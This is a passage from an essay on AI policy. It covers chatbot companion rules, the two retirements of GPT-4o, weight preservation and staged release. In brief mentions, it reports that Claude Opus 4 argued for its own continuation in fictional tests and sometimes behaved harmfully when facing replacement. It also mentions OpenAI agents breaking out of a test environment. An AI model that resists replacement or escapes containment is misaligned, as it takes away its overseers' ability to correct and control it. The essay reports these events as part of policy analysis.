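California has so far concentrated on children. A 2025 law, SB 243, requires chatbot operators to remind minors periodically that they are talking to an AI and should take a break (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026). The reminders are due every three hours, according to AI Law Wiki. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter law, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after receiving tips from ChatGPT. It will limit how long minors can use chatbots and require operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). OpenAI supported the law.

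China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, also protect adults. They apply to services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude customer service, work assistance and education. Providers must remind users after more than two hours of continuous use and show a pop-up when they detect signs of dependence, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). They also may not aim to replace people's social contacts or to induce dependence, according to *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社.

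Time-based reminders do little about manipulative farewells. Someone who chats for half an hour six times a day may never reach two hours of continuous use, and a guilt-inducing reply after 20 minutes triggers no reminder. People may also dismiss the notices without reading them, much as users of Claude Code approve nearly every permission request. According to 智通財經's *Notice of the State Internet Information Office seeking public comments* (2025), a December 2025 draft of the Chinese rules required providers to offer a convenient way to leave, forbade them to stop users from leaving, and told them to end the service promptly when a user asked to leave through a button or a keyword. Under such a rule, a provider would find it hard to defend a chatbot that answered a clear request to leave with "one more thing".

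The Chinese rules also caused the kind of abrupt loss that makes dependence painful. Doubao and Qwen, two general assistants from ByteDance and Alibaba, had let users create characters with fixed personalities. Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?*, for the *South China Morning Post*, that both companies decided to remove these features before the rules took effect. Doubao gave its users twelve days' notice and kept their data available in the app for three months afterwards. Qwen announced on a Saturday that user-created characters would stop working the following Friday, and that users would lose their earlier conversations with them. Users protested about the lost chats, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026). A regulator could reduce this harm by requiring providers to give users a minimum period of notice and a copy of their conversations whenever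 they close a companion service.

### The two removals of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. The model had been the default for 451 days, by Wu's count, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. During the launch broadcast, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Most users lost access to it immediately. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

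In September 2025, users learned that they might not get GPT-4o even when they had chosen it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch to another model mid-conversation if the subject became sensitive or emotional. People who valued GPT-4o as a confidant could therefore lose it when it mattered most to them.

OpenAI (2026) gave fifteen days' notice of the final retirement, announcing on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model in August 2025 because some customers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. The company said it had since given newer models more personality and let users adjust their tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

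That percentage makes the group seem smaller than it was. In a service with 100 million daily users, 0.1% is 100,000 people. If OpenAI counted all its users, the figure included free users, who could not choose GPT-4o, so the share among users who could must have been higher.

According to OpenAI's help pages, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks. That gave organisations about nine weeks from the announcement, compared with two for individual users, including those who talked to the model every evening.

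### What the protesters said they had lost

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the #keep4o hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 13% expressed practical dependence on GPT-4o. Some of these users said they had spent a lot of time learning how to instruct it, and one called its loss without notice "a huge blow to business". About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 6% expressed both. One user had named the assistant Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another regretted not being able to say goodbye.

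Many of the protesters also objected to having no say. Lai found demands about rights and choice in 52% of posts that described a loss of choice with words such as "forced" or "imposed", and in about 15% of the other posts. Only 31 posts used such strong language, and someone who writes that a company forced a change on them is already close to complaining about rights. The result is suggestive, but it can't prove that a choice of models would have prevented the protest.

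Wu's larger study covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. The posts that made demands asked for more than the model's return:

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and take responsibility | 46% |
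| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop changing how the model behaves, for example by switching models | 21% |
| Give users control over which model they use | 20% |
| Provide fair notice, time to move and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Preserve the model for the long term or allow independent use | 4% |
| Pay compensation or offer other redress | 1% |

Both studies draw on posts by people who joined a protest, so neither shows how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's users. A few people may also have written many of the posts, which came from only 381 accounts in Lai's study (nearly four posts each on average) and 6,270 in Wu's (nearly ten each). Posts for a public audience may exaggerate grief or anger. Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify the posts and has not finished checking its reliability, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the broad pattern.

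The same problem affects the finding that only 2.3% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Lai explains their rarity with the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving an unsatisfactory service) and voice (trying to change it). If users believe that their companion exists only inside one model, they cannot take it elsewhere, so protest is their only option. This is plausible for the user who wrote about Rui. But people who had happily moved to another assistant had little reason to post under #keep4o, so a sample of those posts would have missed them.

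### Soulmate and Replika

People had lost AI companions in other ways before GPT-4o. When the companion app Soulmate closed, its users lost the whole service. The communication researcher Jaime Banks, whose study Lai summarises, found that they described the end as a deletion, a departure or a death. Their response depended partly on what they thought the companion was. Some saw it as an idea or a personality and tried to recreate it on another service, while others saw it as bound to the app and mourned it.

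Replika stayed open but removed erotic role-play in 2023. Users still had a companion with the same name on their phones, but they described the change as its death and felt betrayed by the company. The removal of GPT-4o fell between these cases because ChatGPT remained available but lost one of its models.

| Case | What users lost | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Soulmate | The whole app | Try to recreate the companion elsewhere |
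| Replika, 2023 | Erotic role-play | Talk to the changed companion |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | The model, for a few days | Use GPT-5, or pay to return to GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | The model in ChatGPT | Use newer models with an adjustable tone |
| Doubao and Qwen, July 2026 | Characters they had created | Use the ordinary assistant |

A copy of their data would have helped Soulmate's users most, because they could have given another chatbot their companion's history and way of speaking. It would have helped Replika's users less, because they still had their companion's history but missed a behaviour that the company no longer allowed.

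### When users defend a model that should be withdrawn

Attachment can delay a change that would make users safer. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, argues that once many people are attached to a model, its developer and regulators have less time to change it without provoking a serious backlash. Naito examined 150 posts from the first two days after GPT-4o was removed in August and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The sample is small and comes mostly from one platform, and it doesn't show whether the reaction prevented any changes.

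OpenAI's conduct is better evidence. Later in August 2025, it said that GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o included a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance." It had already restored GPT-4o for paying customers, so it was selling them a model that it considered worse in this respect. Commercial pressure from a vocal group kept the model in use for another six months.

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested whether GPT-4o was in fact less safe than two later OpenAI models by running all three through 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. An automated judge scored 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

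| Quality | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| Avoiding harmful or unqualified advice | 9.7 | 9.3 |
| Overall score | 9.1 | 9.2 |

The difference in empathy was not statistically significant, so the test did not support the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. GPT-4o was worse at noticing danger. In the early exchanges of a conversation with a minor about self-harm, it scored 3.6 for crisis recognition, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But GPT-4o was better at withholding advice that should come from a professional, and the overall scores did not differ significantly. Keeman and Keeman therefore describe a trade-off between the models.

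Their test can only partly show whether the protest was justified. It used GPT-5-mini rather than the models that most paying customers would have moved to. It also accessed GPT-4o through OpenAI's service for developers, with a short standard instruction and no memory of earlier chats. A ten-message script cannot reproduce the year of shared jokes that a user might have missed. The low score in the self-harm conversation is still a good reason to withdraw or restrict a model, because the people most at risk may be among those most attached to it.

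Withdrawing a model suddenly can also harm people. Some protesters wrote that GPT-4o calmed them when they were depressed, and people who rely on a chatbot in this way may have no other support when it disappears. Public posts expressing grief are evidence of distress, but not necessarily of lasting injury. None of these studies followed such people to see whether their health got worse, so the size of this harm is unknown.

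A developer has to weigh both harms when it sets the removal date. In an invented example, a model misses crises that its successor would catch, which leads to one serious injury a week. Removing the model overnight would cause six serious injuries among attached users. Two weeks' notice would reduce this to two, and 90 days' notice to one.

| Notice | Injuries from removal | Injuries while the model stays | Total |
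|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Two weeks | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 90 days | 1 | 13 | 14 |

Two weeks is best in this example. If the model caused five injuries a week, the developer should remove it immediately and focus on helping the people affected. If it were no more dangerous than its successor, 90 days would be better, and the only cost would be that of running it.

A developer can also remove the danger while keeping most of the model. OpenAI tried to do this by switching emotional conversations to another model, which didn't require retiring the old one. The protesters opposed this, among other changes, partly because it overrode the model they had chosen in the menu. Telling users when a switch happens, and why, would answer that objection while keeping the protection. Another option is to close an old model to new users well before retiring it, so that nobody else becomes attached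 to it while existing users prepare to leave.

### Notice, legacy access and stored weights

OpenAI has since given longer notice for other models. On 28 May 2026, it announced in its *Model Release Notes* that GPT-4.5 would leave ChatGPT after 30 days and o3 after 90. Longer notice gives people time to save their chats, test a replacement and say goodbye. It is unlikely to satisfy everyone, since only 12% of the posts with demands in Wu's study asked for a fair transition, while 42% asked for GPT-4o to be restored or kept.

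Legacy access, which lets people keep using an old model after a new one becomes the default, gives them more time to adjust. Naito recommends a short overlap. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were both available to paying customers for about six months, and by the end most use had moved to newer models. Yet #keep4o posts peaked around the February retirement, exceeding their August level. The overlap may have helped the many users who switched without protest but done little for those who stayed. Its end date was also announced only fifteen days ahead, so until then users who hoped to keep the model had no reason to prepare for losing it. An overlap would probably work better if the end date were announced at the start.

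Keeping every old model available would be expensive. Each one needs its own chips, even if few people use it, and Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* describes the cost as roughly proportional to the number of models served. Storing the weights of a model that isn't running is much cheaper. In November 2025, Anthropic therefore committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of those it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists.

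Anthropic had several reasons, including research on old models and the interests of users who value them. It also hopes to make its models less likely to resist replacement. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and it sometimes behaved harmfully when the test left it no other means. Anthropic's most speculative reason is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. It now interviews each model before retirement and records the answers, but doesn't promise to act on them. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement but asked for more support for users attached to particular models, and Anthropic published guidance for them.

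A company that stores a retired model's weights can bring the model back, but storing them gives users no right to its return. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, praises the commitment as going further than anything at other AI companies but points out that practical access to old models is still missing. Anthropic has provided such access for one model, Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users, and to developers on request, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It has not promised this for other models. The commitment to preserve weights would also lapse if the company closed. Bringing back a familiar assistant takes more than its weights, since the instructions around the model and the user's saved chats also shape how it replies.

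Keeping a model's weights still makes it easier to withdraw the model when its safety is in doubt. A developer that cannot undo a mistaken withdrawal, because it has deleted the weights, has a reason to wait for strong evidence. With the weights preserved, it can withdraw the model on weaker evidence, investigate, and restore it if the suspicion proves wrong. But users who know that a model can come back have a reason to keep protesting, and the success of the August campaign showed them that protest can work. A developer can limit this by announcing, when it withdraws a model, which findings would lead it to restore the model and when it will decide.

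## Introducing AI gradually so that society can adjust

Withdrawing an AI assistant disrupts fewer people while few rely on it. Developers can therefore limit this disruption by making a system available in steps, an approach they call staged release. The delay also gives everyone else time to prepare. For example, a bank can teach its staff to recognise AI-written scam emails before criminals send millions of them.

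A developer can expand four features of a release in steps, and also has to choose how much time to leave between steps.

| What grows | A small step | A larger step |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Publishing a small version of a model | Publishing the full-size version |
| Number of users | Fifty selected organisations | Anyone with an account |
| Permissions | An agent may read a mailbox | It may also send and delete messages |
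| Fields of use | A hospital's appointment letters | Its discharge letters |

A release can be gradual in how many users it reaches but sudden in what it allows the system to do. For example, an update might reach only 1% of users but be able to send email from their accounts immediately. Few people are then at risk, but each of them faces the full risk. There is no standard timetable for gradual release. Solaiman (2023) writes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes several weeks and sometimes years.

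### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why it is so difficult to control a technology at the right time. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908, a government could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Today the harms are obvious, but changing the car also means changing the many things that depend on it.

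Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve this. He advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes his definition, under which people must be able to discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake must do little damage, and they must be able to repair that damage quickly and at little expense. Genus and Stirling draw further advice from the book:

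- Prefer decisions with a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy if the decision turns out to be wrong.
- If nobody knows that cost yet, choose an option with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes less money.
- Keep several alternatives available instead of relying on one technology.
- Be wary of large units, long lead times and specialised infrastructure, which save money while all goes well but make a change of course slow and expensive.

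A school that wants an AI tutor could rent one by the month for two classes, keep its textbooks and test the pupils every term. If renting the tutor was a mistake, the school would notice within a term and could stop renewing the contract. The mistake would be much harder to correct if the school had signed a five-year contract for every class and sold its textbooks.

Croy objects that making a system easy to correct costs money, and that people cannot tell early on how much to spend. For example, nobody in 1908 could have set a budget for monitoring air pollution. Collingridge thought that people could judge a system's flexibility without predicting how it would interact with its surroundings. Croy replies that flexibility is worth paying for only if mistakes are likely to be serious, and judging that requires a prediction. He thinks a less flexible approach can be just as reasonable for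 urgent problems, such as finding a cure for AIDS.

Croy also points out that people are seldom completely ignorant of a new technology's effects. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could predict its effects much better than anyone could have predicted those of the car in 1908. Similarly, nobody can predict every effect the next AI assistant will have on schools, but teachers have already seen the effects of earlier ones.

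### What a trial is worth

Economics offers a partial answer to Croy's question of how much flexibility to buy. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions that are impossible to reverse. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains the idea with a piece of land that its owner can develop now or leave alone for the time being. Development is permanent, and the owner will learn only later whether the land was worth more undeveloped. If the owner compares the average outcomes today and picks the better one, the comparison leaves out the benefit of deciding later with more information. That benefit is the option value:

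option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

Here E is the expected value. The first term is what the owner can expect from choosing after learning the facts, and the second is what they can expect from choosing now. The difference is never negative, because an owner who learns the facts can still make the choice they would have made without them.

The same reasoning applies to releasing an assistant. Suppose that a full release gains 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 20 with probability 0.4, counting the effects on everyone (all figures are invented). A trial costs 1, reveals which case is true, and limits the loss to 2 if the assistant is harmful. The developer's choices have these expected values:

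- releasing to everyone: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- not releasing: 0
- running a trial first: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 − 1 = 4.2

The developer should release the assistant only with a trial, which gives the release a value of 4.2. Withdrawing the assistant means a loss of 2, which includes the harm during the trial and the disruption when it ends. The trial remains worthwhile as long as this loss is below 12.5, where its value would be zero (6 − 0.4 × 12.5 − 1 = 0).

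Whether a trial is the best choice depends on *p*, the probability that the assistant is beneficial. A full release is worth 30*p* − 20 and a trial is worth 12*p* − 3. The trial is best when *p* is between 25% and about 94%. Below that range, the developer should drop the assistant, and above it, a full release is worth more. A minor correction that is almost certainly harmless can go to everyone at once.

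Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, conclude that an efficient policy will generally restrict the risky activity somewhat. But the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, stresses that delay gains nothing unless people learn more in the meantime. The chapter also describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary values correctly. Similarly, whether the harm from an assistant is 20 or 200 will usually matter more than the details of the formula.

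### The argument for gradual release

Someone who recommends gradual release for AI is assuming that the world works roughly like this trial. The argument has three premises:

1. Small steps reveal a system's harms while those harms are still limited.
2. Companies, governments and the public learn from what they see.
3. They respond before the next step.

If all three are true, society will be better prepared for each new ability than if it had arrived all at once.

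OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019 because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It first published a version with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November. The company hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). OpenAI's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes how the company used the time between releases to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

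OpenAI learned some things in the intervals between releases. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports a Cornell University survey in which people rated the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The medium version scored 6.07, the large one 6.72 and the full one 6.91. Because the last increase was so small, OpenAI was more inclined to publish the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of actual misuse.

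Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, wanted the release to serve as a precedent. He told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need many examples of how to handle high-stakes work and would have to create them themselves. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the gradual release but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted".

OpenAI later based its general policy, which it calls iterative deployment, on this kind of learning. It releases a series of increasingly capable systems and uses its experience with each one to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and introduce regulation while the stakes are fairly low. In 2026, limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures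 that OpenAI's tests had missed, so the company paused access and restored it with better safeguards, as described in its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

### What society does with the time

A delay reduces harm only if people use it to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what this preparation could involve, and defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI ability that has already spread to a given extent. For example, a company adapts by training its staff to recognise fraudulent emails. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests is instead changing the ability itself.

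Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, and illustrate each with the example of criminals who use AI to write personalised emails that trick employees into giving away passwords. Making employees' names and addresses harder to find is avoidance, because it reduces the number of these emails. Staff training and warning tools are defences, because they make the emails less likely to succeed. A company can prepare a remedy by placing false documents on its servers, so that a thief can't tell which stolen plans are genuine.

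To adjust to AI, society must repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives society more time to do this. For example, they describe how two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to protect infrastructure from cyberattacks before AI tools for finding software flaws became widely available.

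Anthropic used the time in a similar way when it released its Mythos model in 2026. The model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which made it useful to people who protect computer systems but dangerous in the hands of attackers. According to Perez, Anthropic had been working with roughly fifty partner organisations through Project Glasswing since early April and planned to admit more. In June, Anthropic removed some safeguards from Claude Mythos 5 and offered it only to selected security teams and infrastructure companies, through a programme it ran with the government. The public got the same model under the name Claude Fable 5, with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

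Suppose, using invented figures, that such a model can find 600 serious flaws in widely used software and that defenders fix 50 a week. Fixing them all takes twelve weeks, so if attackers get an equally capable model after eight, 200 flaws are still open. The head start still helps, because without it the attackers would have had all 600. But a fix protects only those who install it, and a small hospital with one overworked technician may take months to do so.

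### Harms that a small trial cannot show

Introducing a system in small steps is least likely to reveal harms that depend on how many people use it. A larger trial would eventually reveal a rare harm, but some harms don't exist until use is widespread, just as cars didn't cause traffic jams until many people drove them.

A trial with few users can miss the harm an AI system would cause on full release, and can also measure a benefit that would then disappear. Suppose 100 people apply for a job, and an AI assistant lets each of its users send ten applications in the time one used to take. In a trial with one user, the employer receives 109 applications, which is hardly noticeable, and the user's share of them rises from 1% to about 9%, so the trial looks like a success. Once all 100 people have the assistant, the employer has to read 1,000 applications, ten times as many as before, and each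 person's share is back to 1%.

A trial that misses harms can be worse than no trial. The earlier calculation assumed that the trial always detected a harmful assistant. If it does so only with probability *q*, and the developer releases any undetected harmful assistant to everyone and loses 20, the trial is worth 7.2*q* − 3, so it is worthwhile only if *q* is above about 42%. With no chance of detection, the trial is worth −3, compared with −2 for immediate release, because the developer pays for the trial and then releases the assistant anyway.

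The developer can catch some of these harms by offering the assistant to every job seeker in one town instead of 1% of job seekers nationwide. Employers in that town would soon notice the extra letters. Such a trial works less well for effects that cross local borders, such as fake election videos or a worldwide fall in demand for translators.

When models are released in steps of increasing ability, a smaller model may not show what a larger one will do. GPT-2's credibility scores rose smoothly, so the earlier versions were a good guide to the last. But Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that models can change in ways that make existing precautions stop working, and that people who wait for visible harm while the technology improves exponentially will respond too late. OpenAI partly agrees, writing in *How we think about safety and alignment* that lessons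 from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. This is a reason to take smaller steps in ability and to test each model in closed conditions before anyone outside the company can use it. It is not much of a reason to skip the steps, since a sudden jump would give people even less information.

### Disagreement about what a release has taught

Even when a step in a gradual release produces evidence, people may draw opposite conclusions from it. If nobody seems to have misused GPT-2, the model may have been harmless, the caution may have worked, or the misuse may have gone unnoticed. OpenAI admitted in 2019 that it could not be aware of all threats.

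By 2025, OpenAI attributed its decision to withhold GPT-2 to its earlier expectation of a single sudden breakthrough in AI. It had treated its existing systems with "outsized caution" as practice for that moment. Miles Brundage, who had led its policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way", Fortune (2025) reported. He argued that GPT-2's gradual release had already been iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*.

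Brundage's account fits the events better. OpenAI published the model in four sizes over nine months and studied the effects along the way, which is what its later policy recommends. The disagreement affects what a company should do the next time a model might be dangerous. If the 2019 caution was an overreaction, the company should hesitate less. But if it was a reasonable precaution against a risk that turned out to be small, the company should do the same again and expect most such precautions to look unnecessary afterwards.

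Genus and Stirling report Collingridge's argument that experts often serve the large organisations that commission their work and tend to be too optimistic. A company coming to view its own technology more favourably is consistent with this argument. The developer usually chooses who takes part in a staged release, so outside testers may fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* therefore proposes a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets early access. The board could also choose kinds of users that the developer wouldn't have thought of. It would need to see the evidence too, because otherwise the developer could still decide alone what the trial had shown.

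### Institutions that are slower than releases

Public institutions are often slow to act on problems they already understand. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to introduce measures against smoking after its harms became widely understood. They say action can be held up because the relevant people don't share an understanding of the problem, because no organisation has the money and skill to act, or because governments have to coordinate. If new AI models arrive every four months and a law takes two years, six more models will be in use by the time it takes effect.

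Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. When the response is slow, the harm can also continue after it arrives. In an example from Bernardi and colleagues, AI displaces many workers at once, and the resulting anger and economic trouble destabilise society. Governments that respond only then face a harder problem than if they had dealt with the first job losses.

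Some institutions have become faster, though. In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues complained that Britain's AI Safety Institute had not received leading models before release. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements with the government's AI testing body that year, and by May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined them, as Perez records. In June, the government asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. The company protested but complied, and released the model in July. But a delay of a few weeks helps mainly with problems that officials and engineers can fix themselves, and does little for schools or courts that need a year to change their rules.

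A fixed timetable cannot ensure that people respond to one step before the next begins. OpenAI continued its staged release of GPT-2 partly to give other developers a complete example of one. A developer could instead tie each step to a condition. For instance, it might let an agent send payments only after the bank has shown that it can reverse a mistaken payment within a day. If the bank takes longer than expected to show this, the developer would delay the step. Most developers would be reluctant to accept such a condition because another organisation would then control their launch date.

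### Competitors who do not wait

A developer can slow its own release but not other people's. While OpenAI was holding back the larger versions of GPT-2, several researchers replicated its work in whole or in part, according to CSET at Georgetown University. One of them, Conor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy. By November 2019, others had already released larger language models, and OpenAI conceded that motivated people could replicate one without its help.

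Leaks can also end a staged release early. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before publishing the weights. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked after 12 days. Meta's Llama model leaked one week after the company made it available to researchers on request, according to Bernardi and colleagues.

Even without leaks, falling costs shorten the time a developer can give society to adjust. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required.

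Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, calls the time between an ability's first demonstration and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer" (The Cognitive Revolution, *Helen Toner*). In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that society should make the most of this time instead of trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. Her view is persuasive for a model that others will soon be able to copy. If competitors need nine months to match it, holding it back for two years gives defenders hardly any more time than holding it back for nine months. The value of the delay then depends on what defenders do during those months. A staged release is still useful when competitors can copy the model, because a company that tests its own assistant on a few users first protects the rest from that assistant's particular faults.

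Competition can also leave fewer alternatives to turn to when a technology causes problems. Collingridge thought that rivals tend to improve the same technology and stop exploring others. If every supplier of school software builds its product around the same kind of chatbot, a school that regrets its choice can switch suppliers but will still get that kind of chatbot.

### When small steps make leaving harder

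Slow adoption gives people time to notice problems, but they can also become dependent on the system during that time. The travel insurer's agent became harder to stop through a series of changes, none of them dramatic. If the insurer had replaced all its clerks in one day, the directors would probably have asked what would happen if the agent failed.

Bergen finds the same weakness in step-by-step plans for burying nuclear waste, where each decision builds on the ones before it. Groups that benefit from a technology also form around it and then obstruct attempts to control it, as *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, points out.

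Expectations can speed this up. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners expect demand for electricity to grow, so they build more power stations to be safe. Consumers get used to the extra supply, demand grows, and the forecast seems to have been right. The same could happen to a law firm that expects AI to do most of its research and stops hiring junior lawyers. After a few years it would have nobody else to do the research, which would seem to confirm the forecast.

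In terms of the earlier calculation, the loss on exit grows while the trial continues. Suppose the loss starts at 2 and rises by 1.5 a month. It reaches 12.5 after seven months, so a trial that takes longer than that to reveal the harm is no longer worth running. After a year it reaches 20, the same as the loss from a full release, so the trial no longer limits the damage.

This dependence weakens the case for gradual release only if adoption is slow and learning about the harms is even slower. A developer or employer can respond by making the trial end on a fixed date unless someone decides to extend it. A law firm that uses AI for research, for example, would then have to check every year whether it could still do the research without AI. Without an end date, the trial continues and nobody reviews it unless somebody objects. A sudden release would also make people dependent, but faster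 and with less knowledge of the harms.

### The cost of waiting

Holding back a useful system also does harm, though the victims are harder to identify. If an assistant would help doctors recognise a rare disease, limiting it to a trial will leave some other patients undiagnosed. Restricting the fields in which a system can be used does similar harm. Filtering out a model's knowledge of viruses might hinder terrorists, but Bernardi and colleagues point out that it can also hinder students and scientists trying to fight disease.

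Delay can also have irreversible effects. The OECD discusses this in the context of climate policy, where postponing action avoids unrecoverable spending but lets the planet warm. Project Glasswing involved a comparable choice. Organisations outside the programme could not use Mythos to find flaws in their own systems, and attackers might have found those flaws first by other means.

Suppose that the trial of the invented assistant takes so long that the benefit of a good assistant falls from 10 to 8. With a 60% chance that the assistant is good, the trial is still worth 3, which is better than releasing it immediately or not at all. With a 90% chance, releasing it immediately is worth 7, while the slow trial is worth only 6. Long trials therefore make sense when people are seriously uncertain about a system or when it could do very great harm. For most updates to a writing assistant, a few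 days of testing may be enough.

The calculation assumes that the people who benefit also bear the risk. A patient waiting for a diagnosis might accept a risk that falls mostly on him. He has less claim to the benefit if the risk falls on strangers, as it would if the model helped a few users attack hospitals.

### The 2026 proposals to pace development

If only one company waits, it loses customers and may give society very little extra time to adjust. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind.

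On 12 September, Amodei went further in an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, according to Perez, proposed embedding evaluators in the companies and coordinating checkpoints tied to what models can do. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to accepting embedded evaluators.

These ideas address several weaknesses of gradual release. Evaluators who work inside a company could see how a model behaves before the public gets it, and would depend less on the company's own account. With shared checkpoints, companies would lose less business by waiting. Suppose four companies are equally advanced and each would lose a tenth of its customers by pausing alone for three months. If all four pause, none loses customers to the others, and society gets the full three months to adjust. If one continues, the other three lose customers to it,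 and their delay gives the public little protection.

But an endorsement doesn't oblige anyone to pause, and each company would be tempted to interpret a checkpoint generously if it thought it was ahead. Developers outside the four companies could also catch up during a pause. Governments could make the pace compulsory, but that has drawbacks too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* points to the decades of diplomacy, investment and even military confrontation that nuclear nonproliferation has required. Those efforts could partly work because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

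A voluntary pause among a few companies is much easier to arrange, and easier to abandon if it turns out to be a mistake, so it is probably worth trying as long as governments and defenders have plans for using the time. A three-month pause in which no hospital fixes its software and no regulator hires an engineer would mostly postpone the same problems. Perez adds that the proposals concern how fast companies develop new abilities and do not settle how to stop a system already in operation or who would have the authority to halt it.

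## Who may order an AI system to be disconnected

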